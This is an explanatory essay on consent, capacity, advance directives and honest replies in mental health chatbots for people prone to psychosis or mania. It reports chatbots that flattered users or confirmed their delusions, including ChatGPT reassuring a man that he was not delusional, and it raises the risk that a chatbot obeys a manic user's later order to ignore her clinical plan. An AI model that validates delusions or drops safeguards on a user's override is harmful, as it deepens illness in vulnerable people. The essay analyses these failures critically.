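A patient with capacity may still not have given informed consent. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person with capacity who knows and understands what matters to the decision and remains free to withdraw. The woman in case A has the capacity to decide about the chatbot, but her agreement would fall short of informed consent if the clinic had not mentioned the risk of mania, or if she thought she would lose her appointments by refusing.

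### What the clinic should tell her

Clinics use much software that patients never hear about, and nobody expects patients to consent to the program that books their appointments. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review from outside psychiatry, proposes that clinicians should disclose a system if it matters enough to the patient, for example when AI meaningfully influences her treatment, when her data will be used outside ordinary care, or when a chatbot deals with her directly.

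By that standard the clinic in case A clearly has to disclose the chatbot. It should tell the woman at least six things:

- A program writes the replies, and possibly nobody reads what she types. If staff do look at the conversations, she should know when and how often.
- The chatbot may fail to recognise a crisis, and it cannot examine or visit her. She needs a telephone number that a person answers, including at night.
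- Some people prone to psychosis or mania have become ill while using chatbots heavily, and her history puts her at higher risk than most users.
- Certain people and companies will see and keep her conversations. She should know who they are, how long they keep the data and what else they may do with it.
- The company may update the chatbot, which could then answer the same message differently.
- If she declines, she can keep a paper diary and will have the same appointments as before.

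The risk of mania is the hardest of these to word, because nobody knows how large it is or whether chatbots cause it. The clinic could say: "Some people with bipolar disorder have become manic while using chatbots a lot. We don't know how often this happens, or whether the chatbot helped cause it. You have had three episodes, so please tell us if you start using it late at night."

Privacy depends on who supplies the chatbot. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, explain that the main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care organisations and the partners that handle data for them. HIPAA might therefore protect conversations with a chatbot that a clinic provides under contract. It does not protect data that "wellness" products collect (American Psychiatric Association, 2025), even if a patient types the same things into one.

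The law often requires less than this list. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a person deals directly with an AI system, but the disclosure need only cover the fact that a program is replying. An Illinois law of August 2025 requires separate written consent when AI supports behavioural health care, according to the law firm Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025). Another law firm's guide, Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*, advises providers to make this consent revocable and specific to a purpose. Such consent would help in case B, where the woman agreed to use the system as a mood diary and is now planning a company with it.

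Clinics may also be unable to get the information they ought to disclose. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of bills in the 50 US states, found 96 that addressed disclosure or consent in some form. Yet companies generally do not have to provide the safety and outcome data that clinicians and patients need. If a company has given the clinic no figures on relapse, the clinic should tell the woman that too.

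### Terms of service, and the Koko test

The man in case C accepted terms of service, which differ from informed consent in almost every respect. The company wrote them for all its users, so they could not mention anything particular to him. He had nobody to ask about them, and nobody checked whether he had read them. He could not accept the chatbot and refuse the storage of his conversations unless the company offered that choice. Terms of service mainly settle the legal position between a company and its customers. They may be reasonable for that purpose, but a click on "accept" is very weak evidence that a person understood a risk to his health.

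A dispute about Koko, an online service where users ask one another for emotional support, shows how little such an agreement reassures people. In October 2022, Koko allowed people writing replies to use GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to generate a draft that they could edit, send or reject. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test involved about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages. No ethics board reviewed the test, and the law did not require a review.

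In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that users had rated AI-assisted messages more highly than messages people wrote alone. But he added that once people learned a machine had helped, "it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the bot when users joined and had labelled the messages it helped to write. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he also argued consent was unnecessary because users had accepted the standard agreement.

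If Morris's account is right, the use of AI was not secret, so the test is not evidence of how patients react when they discover a hidden chatbot. Labelling a message is still a poor substitute for consent, because the label arrives with the message and gives the reader no chance to refuse it. The high ratings are not evidence of consent either, since people can like a message they would not have agreed to receive. The clearest lesson is that Koko lost trust as soon as its users appeared not to have known about the AI.

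Interviews with college-aged therapy clients in *I Don't Trust AI* suggest how patients might react if a clinic actually concealed its use of AI. The participants expected their counsellors to tell them about any use of AI, and one said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used it in connection with her sessions. The interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is. But if the woman in case A left the clinic, she would lose the people best placed to notice that she was becoming manic.

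Clinicians can also leave patients unaware of AI by forgetting to mention it. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists tried software that records a consultation and drafts the notes. Only two said afterwards that they had asked permission to record. The patients were actors, which may explain some of the omissions, but clinicians in a busy clinic could easily develop the same habit.

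### Therapeutic misconception

A patient can remember everything the clinic told her and still expect too much from a chatbot. In research ethics, *therapeutic misconception* is a trial volunteer's mistaken belief that researchers are choosing the best treatment for them personally, when the aim is to gain knowledge. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon apply the term to users who wrongly believe that a chatbot gives the care, attention or protection that a therapist would. Users can believe this without thinking that the chatbot is human.

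They illustrate it with an invented patient, Jane, who loses her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy two hours from home. Her therapist suggests a chatbot for $10 a month. It will track her mood, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking therapy) and alert the therapist to any major change. Jane and the therapist will meet only when necessary. Jane prefers the chatbot for a while, and tells it things she never told her therapist. Then a new job makes her anxious and she has suicidal thoughts. The chatbot suggests exercises and helplines and alerts the therapist, who rings her. Everything has gone according to plan, but Jane is disappointed because she had expected the chatbot to give her the care she used to get in therapy.

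Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon emphasise Jane's misunderstanding, since her therapist had explained that the chatbot was only a support. But the therapist also stopped the weekly sessions when the chatbot arrived, so in practice it did replace part of the therapy. Better wording could not have removed that contradiction. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon also mention that a therapist might have other reasons for offering a chatbot, such as seeing more patients or earning more. A clinic with such reasons should disclose them.

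They describe four ways the misconception can arise, the most obvious of which is marketing. In 2023 the website of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, stated that the product should not replace clinical care, but also that traditional care is "not always there when it's needed". A reader could reasonably take the second statement as an invitation to use Woebot instead.

The misconception can also come from a *digital therapeutic alliance*, the bond a user feels with a chatbot while working with it towards a goal. In one study, users described Woebot as "a real person that showed concern", although it had reminded them that it was not a person. Companies cannot easily remove this bond, because it encourages people to confide in the chatbot and keep using it, which may partly explain how such products help.

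Biased design is another route to misplaced trust in their account. A chatbot trained mainly on data from one population may give poor advice to people from another, who expected it to work for them. This explains why their trust would be misplaced, but not how they came to trust the chatbot. The problem still matters for patients with psychosis, who may expect the same benefit when a company advertises good results in people with mild anxiety.

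The remaining route is a false sense of independence. A user who can consult a chatbot at any hour may feel that she is managing her illness by herself, even though she has become more isolated or has no other care. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon contrast this with therapy, in which a clinician tries to help a patient regain control of her life through a supportive relationship.

There is only a little evidence on how common therapeutic misconception is. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists* found that some students believed AI could offer therapy comparable to a professional's. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* cites research in which people who used ChatGPT for emotional support described it as professional, reliable and caring. Neither result concerns people with psychosis or mania. Only two of the articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed mentioned the misconception.

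*Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) cites seven lawsuits against OpenAI from late 2025 as support for the theory. According to one, a man with no history of mental illness asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and it reassured him. The courts had not ruled on these claims when Bélisle-Pipon wrote. All seven complaints cite the 2023 paper, so their fit with its theory is not surprising. If the man's account is accurate, however, it is a clear example of the misconception, because he relied on ChatGPT for something close to a psychiatric opinion.

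It is dangerous for a patient using a chatbot to believe that somebody will notice if she becomes ill, whereas calling the chatbot "caring" does her little harm in itself. A clinic can test for the dangerous belief by asking, "If you wrote at three in the morning that you hadn't slept for four days, what would happen next?" If the true answer is "nothing until my appointment" and she replies that a nurse would ring, she has not understood what she is being offered. Reminding her that the chatbot is a machine may not correct this, partly because she already knows it is.

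### When refusing is difficult

A choice can be voluntary even if the alternatives are bad. Nobody has coerced a patient who agrees to surgery because her tumour would otherwise kill her. Voluntariness depends more on whether the person asking for consent has made the alternatives worse.

Suppose a man with depression faces an eight-month wait for therapy. His clinic offers him a chatbot in the meantime, and he keeps his place in the queue. The offer gives him an extra option, so he can consent to it freely, although he would rather see a therapist. If the clinic would move him to the back of the queue for refusing, it would be using the wait to pressure him. It would also be wrong to remove him from the queue after he accepted, on the grounds that he was now receiving treatment. This is harder to notice, because he never refused anything.

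Published guidance protects patients least when they have the fewest options. Pillay's guidelines provide for a human alternative only where one is feasible. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* holds that a patient who refuses AI should not suffer unjustified delay or inferior care, provided that a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A patient facing an eight-month queue may not have such an alternative.

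His consent also doesn't settle whether the queue should be so long. Fiske and colleagues warned in 2019 that health services might use such programs to replace established care, which could worsen existing inequalities. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reports a US poll in which uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI tools. Nearly 60% of the adults who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. Some may have preferred the chatbot, and others may have been unable to pay for anything else. Each could have agreed freely even if the health system treated them unfairly.

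A patient legally detained in hospital depends on the ward psychiatrist for leave and discharge. If that psychiatrist offers him a chatbot, he may well agree to use it in order to look cooperative, even if nobody has threatened him. He might also worry that staff will read his conversations for signs of illness, and staff may in fact do so.

The hospital should not exclude detained patients altogether, since a chatbot could be welcome company on a boring ward. The hospital could have someone outside the treatment team make the offer, state in writing that the patient's answer will not affect leave or discharge, and give him a few days to decide. If staff will use the conversations when they decide about discharge, he needs to know this before he types anything. He would then have good reason to refuse, and the hospital should not treat his refusal as a symptom.

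Even the woman in case A is under some pressure, because she trusts her clinic. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that patients whose own clinicians recruit them for research often assume that anything the clinicians suggest must have a benefit. The clinic could reduce this effect by telling her plainly that it doesn't know whether the chatbot will help.

### The pill with a sensor

Psychiatry has already had to seek consent to electronic monitoring from people who may fear being watched. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Abilify MyCite, a version of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, for schizophrenia and other conditions. Each tablet contained a sensor, about a millimetre wide, that sent a signal on contact with stomach fluid. A patch on the patient's skin detected the signal and passed it to a phone app. The patient could then see a record of her doses in the app, and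 her clinician could see it through a web portal.

When a doctor prescribes tablets that transmit information from inside the body, a common kind of paranoid delusion becomes true. An honest explanation of the tablets might frighten a patient with paranoia, but leaving it out would give him a real reason to distrust the clinic.

*The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia* (Stoychev, Begum and Nazar, 2026) sets out conditions for using sensors to monitor patients in research. Patients must know what data the system collects, who can see it and how long it is kept. Researchers must assess patients' capacity to consent and help those whose capacity is borderline. They must never make monitoring a condition of receiving medication, and patients must be able to stop sharing data at any time without affecting their care. Researchers should also keep asking patients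 how they are experiencing the monitoring, because people with paranoid symptoms may find it threatening.

There is little evidence on whether monitoring makes paranoia worse. Alipour, Gabrielson and Patel (2020), in *Ingestible Sensors and Medication Adherence*, describe a four-week study of 16 people with schizophrenia and 12 with bipolar disorder, 27 of whom completed it. The researchers did not attribute any worsening of psychosis to the sensor system, but they had excluded people with more severe psychosis or mania. *Digital pills*, a review of 18 studies, found that none had examined the link with paranoia in detail. In 14 of the studies, at least one author worked for the companies behind the technology or declared another conflict of interest.

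The same review criticises researchers for treating privacy mainly as data security. Encryption does not help a patient who minds her own doctor knowing when she swallows a tablet. The review also warns that patients could be indirectly coerced, for example if insurers paid only for the version with a sensor. Healthy people may be too ready to approve such monitoring for others. In the survey *Acceptability of and Willingness to Take Digital Pills*, some participants who refused to take the pills themselves thought they would be useful for people with mental disorders or people in prison.

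MyCite also shows the limits of consent, because even a careful explanation of its sensor could not have made up for the missing evidence of benefit. According to its US label, reproduced in NDC List's *Abilify Mycite*, nobody had established that it helped patients to take their medication. A European regulatory committee concluded that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to the NHS's *Abilify MyCite (aripiprazole)*. The manufacturer, Otsuka, withdrew its European application in July 2020 and has since discontinued the product.

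For chatbots, the most useful lesson is to ask for consent to monitoring separately. The woman in case A might want the mood diary but not want software to analyse her writing and alert the clinic. If one signature covers both, she has to accept the monitoring to get the diary. She would also give up more privacy than a MyCite patient did, because her conversations contain her thoughts, whereas the sensor mostly recorded when someone took a tablet.

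### Is consent the wrong tool?

In *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, Dutta Roy (2026) argues that better consent procedures would miss the main problem. Medical ethics usually assumes that a competent patient meets a clinician and agrees to a particular treatment with known risks. Garcia and colleagues discuss the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who used a companion chatbot on Character.ai. None of these conditions held in his case. He could click through the terms of service, but this was consent in form only. The company had already decided to allow romantic characters, to design for long sessions and to release the product without any means of detecting a crisis.

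Dutta Roy therefore turns to political philosophy. John Rawls would ask which rules people would accept if they did not know whether they would be the boy, his mother, an engineer or an investor. Danielle Allen would ask who held power when the company made the rules. Dutta Roy finds Allen's question more compelling but accepts that the institutions it requires don't yet exist. The practical proposals include an independent review council that has patients as members and could delay a product's launch.

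The argument is very strong for case C, where even perfect terms of service would not have made the chatbot less flattering. A detailed form might have made things worse by letting the company argue that he had accepted the risk.

It is weaker for case A, which involves a clinical encounter. The clinic can choose between products, turn off features and decline to offer a chatbot at all. The woman's decision comes after these choices, but it still matters. She may not want a record of her moods on a company's servers, however safe the design is, and a review council cannot decide that for her. Dutta Roy accepts part of this by asking that adults know they are talking to a machine and how companies will protect their data.

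A regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe a drug, and patients then decide whether to take it. A patient's willingness to take an unsafe drug would not justify selling it. Consent to a chatbot is likewise necessary but not sufficient, so clinics should not treat a signed consent form as evidence that the chatbot was fit to offer.

### Withdrawing and renewing consent

Companies keep making decisions about a chatbot after a patient has agreed to use it, and the patient changes too, so consent has to be a continuing process. The woman in case A should be able to stop using the chatbot at any time, and the clinic should explain in advance how to stop and what will happen to her data. Some products let users delete their conversations, but this might not remove anything the clinic has already copied into her medical notes.

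It can be hard for a patient to stop using a chatbot. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that where professionals are scarce, a patient who gives up a chatbot may be giving up her only care. That would be true of Jane, who no longer has weekly sessions, but not of the woman in case A as long as the clinic keeps her appointments. A user may also have become attached to the chatbot and feel that she is abandoning it. The clinic could make stopping easier by ending access after, say, three months unless the patient asks to continue.

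Bokhari and colleagues raise the same issue over much shorter periods. Capacity can change even within one consultation, so they ask whether clinicians should pause a recording or seek consent again when a patient's state changes. The case for seeking consent again is much stronger with a chatbot that a patient uses for months.

The clinic should also ask again after a major update, but not after every small correction, which would teach her to agree without reading. Major updates would include a new underlying model, a new memory feature, a new company receiving her data or a change in how the chatbot responds to a crisis. The clinic's contract should oblige the company to give notice of such changes, because the clinic cannot know without checking whether an update is an improvement. Some are, as when Anthropic's 4.5 models began to recognise an illness that Claude Sonnet 4 had missed for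 a month. Companies can also withdraw a product suddenly. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues describe how the US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave harmful weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders.

A relapse is the most important reason to ask for consent again. In case B, the woman had consented only to a mood diary, and her continued use of the chatbot is not new consent. While she is manic, she may lack the capacity to renew her consent, and the clinic would then need some other basis for letting her continue or for switching the chatbot off. Once she has recovered, the clinic should go through the decision with her again. If she is willing, they could look together at what she wrote during the relapse, which would tell her more about her own risk than any general warning.

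## Supported decisions and instructions given in advance

The simplest solution in case B would be for a psychiatrist to decide whether the woman keeps the chatbot. Two alternatives would give her more say. In supported decision-making, other people help her make her own decision. With an advance directive, she gives instructions while she has capacity, and other people follow them when she has lost it.

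### Article 12 and the case for support

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on the same terms as everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a contract or refusing a treatment. States must also give disabled people access to any support they need to exercise it, with safeguards against abuse.

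In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, concludes that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. It objects that states apply capacity tests in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that assessors presume to know the inner workings of a person's mind, then deny her a basic right if she fails. The committee therefore wants states to abolish every system in which one person decides for another. Support with decisions might come from a trusted friend, someone who has had a similar illness, or a bank that explains its forms in plain language. The person may refuse support, and has a right to take risks and make mistakes. If nobody can find out what she wants, others should act on their best interpretation of her will and preferences, even if they think something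 else would be better for her.

Much of this would help in case B, whatever one thinks of capacity tests. Her sister and a nurse she likes could sit with her somewhere quiet one morning and compare this week's messages to the chatbot with those from her first month. She might notice the difference and decide for herself to stop using it at midnight. The chatbot would make a poor supporter because it could sway her through flattery. The committee warns against undue influence, but the signs it lists (fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation) could all be absent.

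Support does not always work. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an invented patient, Daniel, who has schizophrenia and has stopped taking his tablets. When a psychiatrist recommends that he restart them, he shouts that she wants to poison him. She can give him time to calm down or bring in someone who has recovered from psychosis, but he may still believe this afterwards. If he does, he cannot weigh the benefits of the tablets, however well anyone explains them.

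The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum thinks the committee's position would abandon such people. In *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2016), he points out that under that position a family could not stop a manic relative from spending a lifetime's savings. He also rejects the charge of discrimination, because a delusion about a treatment is relevant to a decision about that treatment, unlike race in hiring. But he concedes that the convention's drafters probably intended the committee's interpretation.

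The World Psychiatric Association has asked the committee to reconsider. ENUSP (2019), a European network of users and survivors of psychiatry, accused the association's journal of calling on governments to ignore international law. The committee was still telling states to abolish substitute decisions last year, as a collection of its recommendations by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows. In England, patients cannot rely on the convention directly in court, according to the National Elf Service's *Disability rights, mental health treatment and the United Nations* (2019), so the Mental Capacity Act would still govern case B there.

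Scholten and colleagues propose a compromise that fits this case well. Clinicians would first help the patient make the decision and then assess her capacity. Someone else would decide only if she still lacked capacity, and would have to make the choice she would have made with it. The best evidence of that choice is usually what she wrote down beforehand.

### Do advance directives work?

Scholten and colleagues found no refusals of all psychiatric treatment in studies covering 402 advance directives, though clinicians sometimes fear that patients will use directives this way. Patients mostly chose between treatments, named people to contact, or made arrangements for their money and pets. In a survey of 1,011 patients in five American cities, at least 66% said they would write a directive with help, but no more than 13% had written one.

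The most common measure of success is whether directives reduce compulsory admission to hospital. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 analysis of five trials in which advance statements reduced the risk by 25%. It also reports a French trial of 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been in hospital involuntarily within the past year. They were randomly assigned to usual care or to an offer of help with a directive. The help came from peer workers, who had their own experience of mental illness and whom the services had trained and employed. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of the group offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the usual-care group.

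This is a substantial difference, but the documents themselves may not explain it. In the first group, 26 fewer patients had a compulsory admission, but only 29 used a directive in a crisis, and staff followed it for 22 of them. To account for the difference, the directives would have had to prevent a compulsory admission almost every time they were used. The conversations with peer workers may also have helped, perhaps by teaching patients to recognise their own early signs. Chance and the clinicians' knowledge of who was in which group may also have contributed.

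The proportion of patients admitted, voluntarily or not, did not clearly differ between the groups. In the control group, every patient who went into hospital had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 in the other group had only voluntary ones. Directives may therefore do more to help patients accept care than to keep them well. This is a reason for a clinic offering a chatbot to write the instructions with the patient instead of giving her a form to fill in at home.

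### Ulysses contracts and the Mental Health Act 2025

In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a patient consents in advance to treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

The law on self-binding directives varies considerably between countries, as Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Dutch law explicitly provides for them. An independent doctor must confirm that the patient has capacity, and the directive must state when compulsory treatment should begin and how long it may last. Getting legal authorisation to act on it can take more than four weeks. German law makes advance refusals binding but does not let patients authorise their own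 compulsory treatment. England and Wales have no specific provision. A patient there can ask in writing for a formal assessment when certain symptoms appear, but professionals still decide whether to admit her.

The *Mental Health Act 2025* will give written wishes a larger role in England and Wales. Section 44 defines an advance choice document as a written statement that a person makes while they have capacity. It records their decisions, wishes or feelings about matters that may arise if they lack capacity when facing psychiatric admission, detention or inpatient treatment. NHS bodies will have to make information about these documents available and help some people write them.

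Section 44 is not yet in force. Some parts of the Act came into force on 18 February 2026, and regulations in April brought in only two more sections, neither of them section 44 (Mental Health Law Online, *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*, 2026). In July, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* still gave no date for most of the rest. The law firm Kennedys expects the first major phase of reform in 2027 (*The UK Mental Health Act 2025*).

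Even then, section 44 will not cover the woman in case B while she is at home. It might cover a wish about using a chatbot on the ward, because that could arise from her detention. But she can write her wishes down without it, and anyone deciding in her best interests under the Mental Capacity Act would already have to consider them.

### Instructions for a chatbot

Morrin and colleagues propose applying the same idea to chatbots through personal instructions, check-ins that prompt the user to reflect, and digital advance statements that build a patient's relapse-prevention plan into the chatbot's behaviour. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes what the instructions might contain. A patient, ideally with a clinician, would list the themes of her past delusions and her early warning signs, and would give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if they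 returned. She could also write a message to herself for the chatbot to show her then. Morrin and colleagues have not tested their proposal.

Shah and Morrin report what a hospital did without any such plan. Their patient, who became manic after taking drugs, refused an antipsychotic partly because of advice from ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and ward staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They consider the restriction proportionate because he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot, and because it was temporary, specific and under review. After he improved and went home, the restriction continued with his consent.

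They recommend that clinicians discuss a "digital safety care plan" with patients, restricting chatbots during acute psychosis where there is a clinical need. The best time to discuss it would be before the patient falls ill. That was impossible for this man, who had no psychiatric history, and it would be impossible for the man in case C. The woman in case A has had three episodes to learn from. While well, she might write:

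> My nurse helped me write this plan for the clinic's chatbot. When I am getting high, I sleep under five hours, start a company and decide my sister is jealous. If I sleep that little two nights running, or use the chatbot after 1 a.m. two nights running, the clinic should ring me the next day. Until we have spoken, the chatbot should keep its answers short, stay off business plans and show me this message: "The last company cost us £6,000, and that one felt brilliant too. Go to bed. Ring your sister in the morning." If a doctor talks to me and finds that I can't make this decision, switch off everything except the mood diary for up to 14 days, even if I object, and then see me again. Leave me my phone, because I need my friends. I can cancel this plan at any time if I have capacity. If I try to cancel it at night, wait until the clinic has spoken to me, but no longer than a day. The plan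 runs out after six months.

The two stages address a difficulty that Scholten and colleagues found in all three countries. A directive is most useful at the first warning signs, but the patient may still have capacity then, in which case it would be wrong to override her refusal of treatment. Early signs therefore lead only to a telephone call and a duller chatbot. The clinic can switch off conversation against her will only after a doctor has found that she lacks capacity.

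The message might also be harder for her to dismiss than other people's warnings, because it is in her own words. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled that he had ignored advice from his family, friends and doctors. She could decide, though, that she had been timid when she wrote the message.

### When she tells the chatbot to ignore it

Five months later, in case B, the woman is awake at one in the morning for the second night in a row, and the message appears. She types that she was frightened of success when she wrote the plan, that she has never thought more clearly, and that the chatbot must ignore the plan.

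Nobody can assess her capacity at that hour, so the plan stays in place until the clinic calls. If she has capacity, she has lost one night's help with her company and can then cancel the plan, even if the nurse thinks doing so is unwise. If she lacks it, the delay has protected her. Holding someone in hospital overnight for the same reason would need far more justification.

Suppose a doctor then finds that she cannot seriously consider that she might be manic. The plan allows the clinic to switch off conversation, but that may not be the best way to follow it. Scholten and colleagues discuss a similar invented patient, Debby, whose crisis plan says she should avoid her ex-husband during a manic episode. Once manic, she insists on seeing him and threatens to leave the hospital. They would try to persuade her to postpone the visit and, if that failed, might allow it with a trusted member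 of staff present, because refusing outright could drive her to see him alone. The woman in case B could similarly download another chatbot that has none of her instructions. Allowing her half an hour in the afternoon on the clinic's chatbot, with her company off limits as a topic, might serve the purpose of her plan better than a ban.

### Can she bind her later self?

Some ethicists argue that a self-binding directive is invalid if illness has changed the patient so much that she is no longer the person who wrote it. Scholten and colleagues report that patients, relatives and professionals in the three countries rarely raised this worry. That does not refute the argument, but the argument is weak for mania because the earlier self normally comes back. Untreated episodes generally end within months, and the woman who wrote the plan then has to live with the debts. The argument is stronger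 for dementia, where the patient may never again hold the views she wrote down.

Ordinary changes of mind are a greater concern. She might have learned during five good months that a short conversation at night helps her sleep, and never updated the plan. The expiry date limits this problem. Her clinic or her sister might also have pressed her into terms she disliked, so it would help to have a peer worker in the room when she writes the plan. People who have made such plans mostly seem to still favour them. In a British trial of joint crisis plans, which patients agree with their clinical team, 90% of those interviewed soon afterwards would recommend one, as would 82% of those interviewed 15 months later.

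### Who starts the plan, and who can end it?

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning, but says that the patient should specify in the directive when it takes effect and when it ends, with no capacity test. Her warning signs alone would then be enough to activate it. But the committee also requires everyone to respect a disabled person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis. Scholten and colleagues argue that these positions conflict, because any clear objection from a manic patient would then cancel her directive. She could therefore override the plan in the situation she wrote it for. Swiss law requires doctors to follow a directive unless they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.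 This may create a similar weakness, because a manic patient's current wishes may be very clear.

A capacity test avoids this problem but gives the clinic a good deal of power. The woman's sister can report the sleepless nights, but the sister may just think the company is a bad idea, so her report should lead only to a telephone call. A doctor who has spoken to the woman should decide whether she has capacity, not the chatbot, even if software helps detect the signs. The doctor should record the reasons so that the woman can challenge them.

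### Can a chatbot honour the plan?

It is not yet known whether any current product could follow such a plan reliably. If the clinic adds the plan to the text the chatbot works from, the woman's later order to ignore it and all her arguments for release will be added to the same text, and the chatbot may obey the more recent instruction. A long conversation may add to the risk, since the chatbots tested in *DelusionEval* discouraged self-harm less reliably in longer conversations.

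Some parts of the plan do not depend on the chatbot's judgement. An ordinary program could display her message at a set hour, and the clinic could switch off conversation if its contract with the chatbot's provider allowed it. Stopping the chatbot from discussing business plans is harder, because she could describe her business as a hobby or a short story. Before she relies on this restriction, clinic staff should test it by playing a manic user who argues with the plan for several nights. They should repeat the test after every major update.

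Human staff do not follow directives perfectly either. Scholten and colleagues report an American study of 90 crises in which the treatment team had consulted the patient's directive. On average, care matched the instructions 67% of the time. The woman should therefore know which parts of her plan the chatbot may fail to carry out, and her sister should have the clinic's number.

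## Truthfulness toward a person with delusions

The man in case C has no advance plan for the chatbot to follow. He might tell the chatbot that it has chosen him for a mission and has been telling him so through its compliments. A false reply could strengthen the delusion and would give him good reason to distrust whoever supplied the chatbot once he recovered. A true reply could also do harm if it frightened or humiliated him.

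Philosophers often define a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. This definition fits chatbots badly, because it is doubtful that they believe or intend anything. It is more useful to ask whether a reply states something false, and whether the company could have predicted that the reply would leave the reader with a false belief. A reply can predictably leave someone with a false belief without stating anything false, for instance if the chatbot tells this man that "not many people notice the connection".

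### Four replies to the man in case C

A reply can agree with his belief, acknowledge the feeling that goes with it, explore the evidence with him or contradict him outright:

- Agreeing: "Yes. I saw something in you that other people miss."
- Acknowledging: "It sounds as though these evenings have come to matter a great deal to you."
- Exploring: "Which compliments made you think so? Could anything else explain them?"
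- Contradicting: "No. I'm a computer program. I haven't chosen you, and there is no mission."

The first reply is false. People who care for someone with dementia sometimes go along with a false belief to spare them distress, but a person with dementia may forget the conversation within an hour. The man in case C will remember the reply and might leave his job for the mission.

The second reply is true and kind, but it does not answer him. If a psychiatrist said it, he would probably realise she had doubts. But he thinks the chatbot communicates with him through hints, so he could easily take the same sentence from the chatbot as a yes.

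The third reply asks him to think about his reasons, but it treats whether the chatbot has chosen him for a mission as an open question when the company, unusually, knows that it has not. A psychiatrist whose patient says that his neighbours are poisoning his water cannot rule it out from her office, so she can honestly explore the possibility with him.

A truthful reply therefore has to include the denial, at least if he asks directly, but it can include the other elements too. The chatbot could say, "No, I haven't chosen you, and the compliments weren't a message. I'm a program, and I praise a lot of people's questions. I can see this has become very important to you, though. How have you been sleeping? Could you show this conversation to a friend tomorrow?"

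### What clinicians do

England's guideline body, NICE, recommends at least 16 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. The therapist treats the delusion as one possible explanation of what the patient has experienced, without endorsing it or arguing against it, and they look for other explanations and test them. The man in case C might ask a friend to type one of his questions into the friend's own account. If the friend got the same praise, the compliments would look less special. The therapist would ask him to predict the result first, because otherwise he could explain away any answer. On average the therapy has a small to moderate effect, so even a skilled therapist often leaves a delusion in place.

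Psychiatrists on a busy ward have little time with each patient. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues, 2014) used recordings of five psychiatrists in their first meetings with 14 patients at a hospital in Rome. It identified 296 extracts in which a psychiatrist addressed a delusion. The psychiatrist asked what the patient believed and why in 127 of these, challenged the belief in 76, raised another explanation in 41, and focused on the patient's emotions in only 24.

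Challenging a delusion sometimes makes patients defensive. When a psychiatrist asked one patient whether there was any chance of a mistake, the patient answered, "I am not wrong at all." Gentler suggestions could also fail. When another patient reported an infestation of worms, the psychiatrist pointed out that the patient's parents disagreed, and the patient replied, "I am decomposing." A third patient responded better to a question about feelings and agreed that the belief was stronger under stress. Zangrilli and colleagues did not measure which approach helped patients in the long run.

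*Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* mentions connecting a symptom with stress or past adversity as a less confrontational option. A psychiatrist could tell the man in case C that people who are short of sleep and seeing little of their friends often find that small remarks take on great importance. This is true, and it gives him another explanation without requiring him to admit that he was foolish.

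Some clinicians avoid talking about delusions with their patients. According to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, many fear that empathy or discussion will make a delusion worse, although patients often want to talk about their beliefs. Avoiding the subject can also be dangerous. In the Rome study, a psychiatrist who kept asking about the worms learned that the patient had been doing something harmful to get rid of them.

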